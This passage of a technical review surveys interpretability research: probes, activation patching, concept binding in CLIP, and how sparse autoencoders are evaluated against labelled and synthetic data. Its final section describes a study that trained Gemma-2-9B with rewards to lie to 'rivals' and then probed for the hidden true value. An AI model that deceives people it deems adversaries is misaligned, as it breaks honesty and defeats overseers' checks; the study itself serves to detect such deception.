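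*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 43 language models from 10 families, with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters. A grammar generated about 7,700 sentences with relative clauses and labelled each one for 12 attributes. One attribute was whether "who" is the subject of the relative clause, as in "the nurse who helped the pilot", or its object, as in "the nurse who the pilot helped". Another was whether the clause interrupts the main sentence or comes at its end. The activations came from each sentence's final full stop.

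The rank correlation was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle ones. In many models, the two attributes of the relative clause also mattered most in the middle layers. Even a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranks, so much of the arrangement depends on something other than the 12 attributes and their interactions.

The ranking differed considerably between models. At layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, the type of relative clause was the most important attribute, and the sentences formed clear groups by type. The same was true at layer 21 of Mamba-790M, a much smaller model with a different architecture. At layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, which is closer to Pythia in size and architecture, this attribute mattered little. Across all 43 models, release date and model family predicted the similarity between two models' rankings better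 than size did, and architecture contributed little.

The finding about size doesn't cover the three smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. Jalouzot and colleagues left them out because the method could not reliably detect the relative-clause attributes in them. Size seems to have made a large difference among these models, so including them might have made it look more important overall. An attribute with low importance may also still be present. If only a few activations carry it, a probe may find it easily even though it hardly affects the distances.

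There is less evidence on sentence type than on tense, because none of these three projects tests it. Klerings and colleagues asked GPT-4o for statements and questions in one of their prompts, but only to make the sentences more varied. M'Charrak, and Mercatali and Freitas, labeled sentence type in dSentences, but they tested autoencoders trained on those sentences, not general language models.

### Shape, texture and colour

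Early research on image models used smaller networks that the researchers trained themselves. In *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images with controlled shape, texture and colour, and chose which of these attributes predicted the correct answer. Training strengthened the attributes that the task needed and suppressed the others without erasing them. When two attributes predicted the answer equally well, the network mainly represented one of them, usually the one that a linear probe could recover more easily before training.

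An easy attribute could even suppress a harder one that predicted the answer better. This helps explain why the networks of Scimeca and colleagues relied on colour when shape would have worked just as well. It also shows why the untrained baseline is useful both for correcting a score and for giving some indication of what the network will learn.

### How visual information reaches the answer

A vision-language model answers questions about images. It turns the image into a series of tokens and processes them together with the tokens of the question. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these tokens supply the visual information for the answer. They mainly studied Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the key experiments on larger Qwen models and models from two other families.

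The test images showed objects in 6 shapes and 6 colours, with 400 examples for each of three tasks. The tasks were to name an object, locate it in the picture, or locate it relative to a second shape in the centre. The model answered every question correctly with the image, and about a quarter of them correctly without it.

Salazar and colleagues used activation patching instead of training probes. They took two images that call for different answers to the same question and copied activations from the model's run on the second image into its run on the first. The score, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the two runs in the probability of the second image's answer that patching closes. For example, if that probability is 0.01 in the first run and 0.96 in the second, and patching raises it to 0.76, the score is 0.75/0.95, or 0.79. A high score means that the copied activations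 carry information that the model uses.

In one experiment, they replaced the activations of the question's tokens at every layer and left those of the image's tokens alone. The answer then had to follow either the question's tokens, which came from the second image's run, or the original image's tokens. The table shows how often it followed the question's tokens:

| Task | Drawn shapes | Natural images |
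|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Position relative to another object | 98% | 91.4% |
| Position in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The model reads an object's identity directly from the image tokens. For relations between objects, it first moves the information into the question's tokens in the middle layers. After that, changing the image tokens no longer affects the answer.

Information about position in the picture takes the direct route for drawn shapes and the indirect route for natural images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may first have to find the object in a cluttered scene. When the prompt listed the possible answers, some of the information about object identity also went through the question's tokens.

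Given these findings, information about a relation should be present at the question's tokens from the middle layers on, so a researcher could probe for it there. A probe could also help show whether an object's identity is missing from those tokens or present but unused, which patching can't do.

When the researchers blocked the direct route, the model switched to the indirect one and still answered correctly. An experiment that only blocks connections can therefore show what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does.

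### Which colour belongs to which shape?

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a red sphere and a blue cube. To tell them apart, a model has to represent which colour goes with which shape, a problem known as *binding*. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) studies binding mainly in CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It also tests DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions.

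Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors of two-object scenes. Some probes identified single attribute values, such as "red", and others identified whole objects, such as "red cube".

| Encoder | Attribute values | Whole objects |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained image encoder | 76% | 71% |
| CLIP image encoder | 94% | 96% |
| Untrained text encoder | 94% | 60% |
| CLIP text encoder | 100% | 100% |

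The probes recovered whole objects as well as single values, so CLIP's vectors contain information about binding. The untrained baseline for images is less certain than it appears in the table. In a control that subtracted vectors belonging to the wrong objects, accuracy on whole objects rose from 71% to 88%, although this subtraction should not make the task easier.

Uselis and colleagues averaged CLIP's vectors for all scenes that contain a given object, such as a red cube. The vector of a two-object scene was close to the sum of the two objects' averages. When the averages also took account of each object's position, these sums explained 84% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors on one set of rendered scenes, compared with 53% for an untrained encoder. Subtracting one object's average from a scene's vector and adding another's produced a vector that behaved like that of a scene with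 the first object replaced by the second.

The separate colours and shapes also explained most of the variation, but they cannot explain binding (which colour goes with which shape). If each scene vector were simply the sum of its attribute values, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere and a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere would both have the vector red + blue + cube + sphere. Subtracting the vectors for the separate values from CLIP's image vectors reduced accuracy on those values from 94% to 5%, but accuracy on whole objects was still 85%. Subtracting the vectors for whole objects reduced accuracy on whole objects to 1%.

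CLIP nevertheless often fails to match such an image with the correct caption. Uselis and colleagues think this is because it has no simple rule for building an object's vector from a colour and a shape. They trained a small network to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of attribute values, then applied the probes to its predictions for scenes made only of held-out combinations. When the network was trained on more than 30% of the possible objects, the probes identified single values with over 80% accuracy. Their accuracy for whole objects never exceeded 20% on the image encoders.

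Two other standard prediction methods gave similar results, so these are probably not due to the prediction network being unsuited to the task. CLIP therefore seems to represent many combinations in ways specific to each one. If so, there is no reason to expect its image and text encoders to represent a combination similarly when it is rare or absent in their training data.

A simple rule for binding can distinguish a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere from one of a red sphere and a blue cube. Let red and cube each have the value 1, and blue and sphere each have the value −1. Adding all four values gives 0 for both pictures. Multiplying each object's colour value by its shape value and then adding the products gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 for the first picture and 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2 for the second.

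Uselis and colleagues found that models can learn a rule of this kind. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes and tested them on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models had to train on about half of them to identify new ones reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, performance rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training grew from 30% to 40%. Across about 500 models, a formula based on multiplication predicted vectors most accurately for the models that generalised best. So CLIP's difficulty is not a general limit of this type of model, although these scenes were far simpler than photographs.

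### Is three the same in dots, fingers and digits?

Colour looks much the same wherever it occurs, but three dots, three raised fingers and the handwritten digit 3 have little in common visually. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested whether 46 image encoders represent the change from two to three as the same direction for dots, fingers, digits and rendered spheres.

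They used 100 images of each number in each of the four types. They matched every image of a two with a similar image of a three and subtracted one image's vector from the other's. They then left out one of these differences at a time and computed its cosine with the average of the rest. If all the differences point in the same direction, the cosines are close to 1. To test whether a direction transfers, they compared the average for one type, such as dots, with the differences for another, such as fingers. As a baseline, they used random pairs instead of matched images.

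Within a single type of image, every encoder had a direction for the change from two to three that was clearly better than the baseline. Between types, only 46.9% of the tests beat it. The results for five encoders show how much this depends on training:

| Encoder | How it learned | Cosine within a type | Best cosine between types | Pairs of types no better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Category labels | 0.45–0.59 | 0.05 | 8 of 12 |
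| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.47–0.61 | 0.12 | 6 of 12 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.52–0.67 | 0.34 | 10 of 12 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.51–0.74 | 0.29 | 0 of 12 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 0.65–0.86 | 0.54 | 0 of 12 |

A cosine as low as 0.03 could exceed the baseline, so the 46.9% includes some very weak links. In MAE, the only links are between dots and spheres. Three dots or spheres usually cover more of the image than two, so this direction might represent area instead of number. Area can't explain the links to handwritten digits in CLIP and SigLIP, because a written 3 doesn't contain more objects than a written 2. Captions probably explain these links, since the word "three" can accompany all four types of image.

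Sonthalia and colleagues also tested changes other than number. The direction from dog to horse transferred between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests, and the direction from young to old transferred between faces and hands in 94.6%. The direction from clean to dirty transferred in 51.8% of tests, and the direction from dry to wet in 18.3%. A direction transfers well when the visible signs stay similar, as a horse's outline does in a sketch, and less well when they change with the object. Encoders whose directions were more consistent within each type also tended to show better transfer between types.

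### What is easy to recover, and at what depth

The easiest attributes to recover are those that one word or one part of an image reveals, and a probe can often find them in the first layers. Attributes that depend on how parts fit together, such as the type of a relative clause or the position of one object relative to another, become prominent in the middle layers.

The depth reported for an attribute also depends on the test, so it means little unless the researcher states which test was used. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B, probes recover tense from the embedding layer, steering tense works best at layers 11 to 13, restoring damaged activations helps most near layer 16, and transfer between languages peaks near layer 25. These results are compatible because a verb's tense can be easy to read long before the model uses it to choose the next verb.

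When an image contains two objects instead of one, a rule that fits how CLIP represents some combinations of colour and shape no longer predicts held-out combinations well. Only a test on held-out combinations reveals this weakness. CLIP would score highly on a test that scores colour and shape separately, as it would for single objects, and its image encoder reaches 96% on a test that scores whole objects.

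## Do features learned without labels match the labelled attributes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately using few features. Neither goal involves attributes such as tense, so an SAE could reconstruct the activations well with features that each respond to a mixture of tense, topic and sentence length. Researchers need labelled data to find out whether the features match attributes that people would recognise.

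### Matching a feature to an attribute

To compute a feature, an SAE usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and sets the total to zero if it is too small. To rebuild the activations, it multiplies each feature's value by that feature's own direction and adds the products together. SAEs differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero:

| Type of SAE | How it limits the active features |
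|---|---|
| ReLU | Training penalises large feature values |
| TopK | Only the k largest features survive for each input |
| BatchTopK | Like TopK, but k is an average over a batch of inputs |
| JumpReLU | Each feature has its own learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | The first few features must also rebuild the activations alone, which pushes general features to the front |
| Matching pursuit | The SAE picks features one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over |

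The simplest way to match a feature to an attribute is to pick the feature that correlates best with the label. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sentences are in the past tense, and one feature is active in 250 of those 500 and in no other sentences, perhaps because it responds to "-ed" but not to irregular forms such as "slept". Its correlation with tense is only 0.58. But if a second feature is active in only the other 250 past-tense sentences, the two together identify tense perfectly. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and a method that allows only one feature per attribute underrates an SAE whose features split in this way.

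In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) describe two more ways features can fail to match attributes. A general feature may not activate in cases that a more specialised feature covers, so a "dog" feature might miss poodles. Two attributes that often occur together may also merge into one feature.

### Four attributes in built sentences

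Mueller and colleagues looked for such failures with the four-attribute grammar mentioned earlier. It produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The attributes have eleven values in all. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labelled active, past, negative and fantasy.

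They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and Gemma-2-2B, which is about thirty times larger. They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the SAEs' training data in steps from 0 to 1. They compared these SAEs with linear probes and with published SAEs that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

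The probes matched the attributes best at correlations up to 0.9, usually by a wide margin. The best SAEs were TopK and the *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE), which learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences instead of from one sentence at a time. The SSAE's score stayed about the same even at a correlation of 1. This is odd, because if all science sentences are positive and all positive sentences are about science, nothing in the data distinguishes the two attributes. The sampling may explain this. Mueller and colleagues chose sentences to come as close as possible to each target correlation, and according to their description, sentiment still varied freely in sentences that weren't about science.

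The published SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the built sentences, except that they were much better at finding the past tense in Gemma. Researchers can therefore use built sentences to test an existing SAE without training a new one.

To find out why the SAEs fell short of the probes, Mueller and colleagues computed the disentanglement and completeness scores described earlier. Most features carried information about only one attribute (high disentanglement), but each attribute was spread over many features (low completeness). They then trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. For most types of SAE, these probes stopped improving at about ten features, but for ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

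The high disentanglement score warrants some caution, because Joshi and colleagues found that extra features can raise it without making an encoding any less mixed.

### Steering one feature moves several attributes

If each feature tracks one attribute, turning up a feature should change its attribute and no others. Mueller and colleagues expected this result and thought any failure would come from a feature having too little effect on its own attribute.

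They took the feature that correlated best with each value, such as "past", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They also added back the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to rebuild, so that only the steering could cause a change. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of all eleven values changed. (The log-odds are the quantity w · h + b in the formula for a logistic probe.)

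The *selectivity* of a feature is the size of its effect on its own value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of the other attributes. Suppose that steering the "past" feature changes the log-odds of "past" by 3 and those of the nine values of voice, sentiment and domain by 1 each. The selectivity is then 3/9, or 0.33. *Independence* is the same ratio from the attribute's side, the effect of its own feature divided by the effects that other attributes' features have on it. The table gives averages, with the highest single score in brackets:

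| SAE | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 (1.25) |
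| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 (1.21) |

Even at the best average selectivity, 0.84, the side effects add up to more than the intended effect. A tense feature that scores 0.29 would change the nine other values, on average, by 38% as much as it changes tense. The features are still somewhat selective, since one that moved every value equally would score only 0.11. Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects, since average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

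Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of SAE in the table.

Features that don't interfere with each other can still move the wrong attributes. Suppose that steering the "past" feature raises the log-odds of "past" by 2 and of "science" by 1, while steering the "science" feature raises "past" by 0.5 and "science" by 3. Steering both raises "past" by 2.5 and "science" by 4. The effects are additive, meaning that the effect of one feature doesn't depend on whether the other is on, but each feature still moves both attributes.

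Steering effects can add up without being selective. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and if the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, adding two vectors has roughly the sum of their separate effects, whatever their directions. To change only one attribute, a vector must also be at right angles to the directions the rest of the model uses to determine the other attributes, and SAE training doesn't ensure this.

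Additivity was almost guaranteed for the SSAEs. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which is also the probes' input, so there were no later layers in which two vectors could interact. The result is more informative for the other types, which they trained on the middle layer.

The feature that best detects an attribute may not be the one that best controls it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen for their influence on the final-layer probe. These features had much larger effects but were slightly less selective.

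The scores come from probes, so they don't directly measure what the model writes, but a few text samples are consistent with them. When steered towards science, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl born with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on fully correlated data, the same kind of steering produced a "brave little girl" with a heart condition, which adds a positive tone to the medical subject.

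### Do labels make a difference?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared labelled and unlabelled methods on a much wider range of attributes in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 descriptions of SAE features for each task, had GPT-4o-mini write text that fitted each description, and collected other text that didn't. The labelled methods learned from just 144 examples per description. The test included harder negative examples that used a related word in another sense, as "bank" can mean the side of a river.

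A difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text fitted a description. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task on the two Gemma models tested. Part of the gap may come from the descriptions, which language models write. If a description is wrong, the SAE feature is tested on something it never responded to, while methods trained on labelled examples can still learn to detect it. However, the comparison also included a version that used the labelled examples to pick the best SAE feature.

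Someone who already knows which attribute they want is therefore usually better off with labels, as Mueller and colleagues also advise. An SAE is more useful for finding attributes that nobody thought to label, but those can't be checked directly against a labelled dataset.

### Objects in collages and edited photographs

In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues combined pictures of separate objects into collages and checked whether an SAE had a feature for each class of object that was active when the object was present. They were testing a new type of SAE, which makes features more stable by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The new type and a less strict version of it scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on this test.

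Detecting a whole object in a collage is fairly easy, and Klotz and colleagues argue that such scenes are too plain to test larger SAEs properly. They used two collections of photographs instead. One shows birds, with labels for 312 attributes such as the colour of the upperparts or the pattern on the breast. The other, COCO, shows everyday scenes, with labels for 80 kinds of object.

Photographs bring back the problem of attributes that occur together. One SAE feature matched the label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball. Labelled photographs alone can't easily show whether such a feature responds to balls or to tennis.

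Klotz and colleagues therefore built image pairs that were meant to differ in one attribute. For synCUB, they gave the image editor Flux2 a photograph of a bird and a second photograph that showed the desired attribute. For example, the editor might change a plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the bird, pose and background the same. For synCOCO, the editor removed every object of one kind from a scene. The researchers didn't add objects, because an added object could look out of place, as a car would in most rooms.

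Klotz and colleagues kept 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 generated scene pairs. A classifier checked the pairs first. People then reviewed every scene pair that was kept, but only the bird pairs that the classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, people rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs and 20.7% of flagged ones. The original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so the share of faulty bird pairs may be slightly higher than their estimate of 10%.

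#### Matching a group of features

To allow for feature splitting, Klotz and colleagues used the original photographs to match each attribute to a group of up to three features. They counted a feature as on whenever it was above zero, and a group as on if any of its features was on. To build each group, they picked the feature that best fit the attribute, set aside the images it covered, and repeated this on the remaining images until the match no longer improved.

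Giving precision more weight than coverage helps when choosing each feature. Suppose 100 images show a spotted breast. Feature A is on for 50 of them, feature B for the other 50, and neither is on for any other image. Feature C is on for all 100, but also for 90 images without spots. By the usual F1 score, C (0.69) beats both A and B (0.67 each). But if the procedure picks C, it covers every spotted breast and is left with 90 false alarms. A version of the score that gives precision more weight rates A and B at 0.83 each and C at 0.58, so it favours features like A and B, which together match the attribute perfectly.

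For all four types of SAE tested, the group of features matched the attributes better than any single feature did. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. Mueller and colleagues found a broadly similar result for sentences.

But the procedure can't handle attributes that an SAE splits into parts, only those it splits into separate cases. Klotz and colleagues motivate the procedure with a "striped belly" that an SAE splits into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly. Both features have to be on to detect a striped belly, but the procedure counts the group as on if either one is.

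#### The perturbation score

The edited pairs then test whether a matched group responds to the attribute itself. If an edit replaces a plain breast with a spotted one, the "spotted" group should switch on and the "plain" group should switch off. Suppose the "spotted" group switches on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, a net change of +0.35, and the "plain" group switches on in 5% and off in 30%, a net change of −0.25. The score is the first net change minus the second, or 0.60. A perfect score is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove objects, so the two datasets' scores aren't directly comparable.

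Klotz and colleagues checked their scores on an SAE with random weights and on random activations. The perturbation score fell almost to zero in both cases, and the matching score clearly dropped. Three existing scores did less well. One, which measures whether images that strongly activate a feature resemble each other, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Another, which measures whether the SAE preserves which images are close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The third, which uses a predictor to relate features to attributes, worked on the scenes but not on the birds.

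The groups matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it means that about one in five unrelated bird attributes seemed to change with each edit. Some of this switching may come from imperfect edits rather than the SAE. The perturbation score counts net changes, so switching equally often in both directions would not raise it.

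#### Larger is not always better

Klotz and colleagues varied the number of SAE features from 128 to 4,096. A larger SAE is more likely to match attributes by chance, so they subtracted the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On CLIP's vectors for the birds, matching improved for TopK SAEs up to 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. For the scenes, matching generally improved with size, but the perturbation score declined in the largest SAEs of three of the four types. The exception was Matryoshka SAEs, which did best at 2,048 features but scored lower overall.

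The best size depends on the data and the encoder. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the decline was milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to bird edits at the largest sizes. Some of the large SAEs trained on birds also had higher error when rebuilding unseen images, which suggests that they had overfitted a dataset too small for them. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but larger SAEs might work well with much more training data.

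### When the true directions are known

In all of these tests, researchers know the attributes but not how the model represents them. If no feature matches tense, the SAE may have missed the tense direction, or the model may not have one. To rule out the second explanation, some researchers leave out the model and generate the activations themselves, making each one by adding up a few directions chosen at random from a large set. Since they know which directions the activations contain, they can tell when the SAE has missed one.

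*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some feature was above 0.8.

When all directions were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

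The 3,200 directions are so crowded in 100 dimensions that many different sets of 20 add up to almost the same point. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the data well without learning the true directions. This setup is probably more crowded than a real model. A random direction in this setup has a cosine of about 0.36 with the direction most similar to it.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, in which that figure is about 0.15. It has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, where a direction can be active only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Directions with the same parent can't be active together, and some directions tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real models probably also represent more attributes than an SAE has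 features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each SAE feature as a detector for the direction closest to it. The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common directions reached 0.974. Having no labels put the SAEs at a disadvantage, but scoring each feature only on the direction it fitted best helped them.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE found the directions. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively badly but found the directions best, and matching pursuit SAEs did the reverse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the directions more tightly, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but found the directions less well. Picking features one by one seems to let them exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Stronger correlations between directions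 also improved reconstruction but made SAEs slightly worse at finding the directions, which fits earlier findings that SAEs merge attributes that occur together.

The two studies disagree about BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it roughly as good as JumpReLU and not far behind the best type. Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench and found BatchTopK far behind TopK. They kept the training settings from their own test, so BatchTopK's poor results may be partly due to those settings rather than its design.

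Both tests favour SAEs in one respect, because every attribute is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs have weaknesses that aren't due to models having more complicated representations. But nobody knows how many directions a real model uses or how strongly they are correlated, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how much an SAE misses in GPT-2 or Gemma.

### Can benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

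On a real model, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested several of these scores by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The probe uses a single feature to detect attributes such as sentiment, and guessing scores 0.50. The editing test checks whether swapping features can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts about the city, such as its language.

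| SAE | Variation explained | One-feature probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Weights that compute the features fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, and the best baseline for probing is not the best one for editing. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

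The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions substantially. It keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This allows a direction made of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every true direction is almost at right angles to the starting point, so a feature can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the true direction. Two random directions typically reach about 0.02.

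The fully random directions are a fairer comparison. They clearly fail at editing but come within 3 points of the trained SAE on the one-feature probe. With about 74,000 features to choose from, one will often correlate with an attribute by chance, so a high score on this probe is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the attribute.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check the benchmarks against known directions. It scored 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one built from the true directions, then tested whether the benchmarks ranked the SAEs in the same order as the average cosine between each SAE's directions and the true ones.

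Two of the benchmarks failed. *Targeted probe perturbation* deletes the features most closely tied to one attribute and measures whether this harms the probe for that attribute more than the probes for related ones. At its usual setting, its scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the true quality of the SAEs. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a probe on data in which two attributes always occur together, then deletes the features for the unwanted one and measures how much of the bias disappears. Its correlation at its usual setting was higher, at 0.65, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500 features instead of 10, better SAEs tended to get worse scores (a correlation of −0.64).

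The same two benchmarks were also unreliable on Gemma-2-2B, where their scores with 500 features deleted fell as the SAEs trained longer. Chanin did not test Mueller and colleagues' selectivity score, which also compares intended effects with side effects but amplifies features instead of deleting them. A similar check on known directions would show how far that score can be trusted.

Probing with a few features was more reliable. Its scores had a correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with true quality, depending on the attributes and the number of features. But the scores soon levelled off near the maximum. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE detected single attributes with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

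A version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable benchmark on Gemma. Its scores separated very different SAEs, but they only poorly separated four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting. Chanin trained each of these four SAEs three times with different random seeds, and on several other benchmarks a different SAE scored best with each seed.

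## What else could produce a high score?

A probe learns whatever separates its training items by label, and the attribute is rarely the only thing that does. Most confounds come from one of five sources. The last row of the table gives a check that can detect confounds from several of these sources but doesn't remove them.

| What the probe may read instead | Usual remedy | What the remedy costs |
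|---|---|---|
| Another attribute that varies with the label | Cross the two attributes | Each added two-valued attribute doubles the number of combinations, and some make no sense |
| Particular words | Test on words that are new to the probe | Fewer words remain for training, and a low score is harder to explain |
| Length or punctuation | Match the lengths, delete the punctuation | The designer discards items or makes them less natural |
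| Position | Compare items at the same position | Every item needs a partner that differs only in its label |
| The wording or layout around the item | Use several templates or framings | Somebody has to write them, and a comparison of models may need about ten |
| Any surface cue | Train a classifier on the cue alone | It finds only the cues that somebody thought to give it |

### Attributes that occur together

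Suppose a probe meant to detect tense really detects whether a sentence is a question. Code past tense and questions as +1, present tense and statements as −1, and make all of these values equally common. Multiplying a sentence's two codes gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. For balanced attributes, the average of these products is the correlation r, so r is the share of sentences whose codes agree minus the share whose codes disagree. The two shares add up to 1, which means that the codes agree in a share of

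(1 + r) / 2

of the sentences. This is also the accuracy of the probe that reads the wrong attribute.

At r = 0.8, a dataset of 4,000 sentences contains 1,800 past questions, 1,800 present statements, 200 past statements and 200 present questions. The question detector gets the 3,600 past questions and present statements right, so it scores 90% on tense. It would score 75% at r = 0.5 and 50% in a crossed dataset, with 1,000 sentences of each kind.

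Accuracy on the 400 exceptions shows which attribute the probe detects. A tense detector that is right 90% of the time should also do well on them, whereas the question detector gets every one wrong. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) recommends reporting accuracy on such exceptions and comparing it with the accuracy of a clean probe, which is trained on data in which the other attribute doesn't vary.

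Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use sentence type even when tense alone is enough for a perfect score. Among the boundaries that classify all the training items correctly, an unpenalised linear probe tends towards the one with the widest gap to the nearest items. Suppose one activation records tense, as ±1 where the sentence marks it weakly and ±3 where it marks it strongly, and another records sentence type as ±1. Suppose also that the weakly marked sentences are all past questions or present statements, so every past statement and present question is strongly marked.

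A probe that reads only tense then leaves a gap of 1. Adding the two activations also classifies every training sentence correctly, but leaves a gap of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Because this gap is larger, the probe gives tense and sentence type equal weight. For a weakly marked past statement, the sum is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe can't determine the tense. Its perfect training accuracy doesn't reveal this problem.

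When two attributes always go together, the data has no exceptions that could show which one a probe detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, either 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are the same, so a probe trained only on prompts with allies could be detecting either one.

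Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival in the test. A probe for the true value, trained on allies, then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, where guessing scores 0.5. The prescribed answer for a rival is the opposite of the true value, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth.

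The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new ally prompts perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival prompts, so the ally prompts did not determine which attribute a probe would follow.

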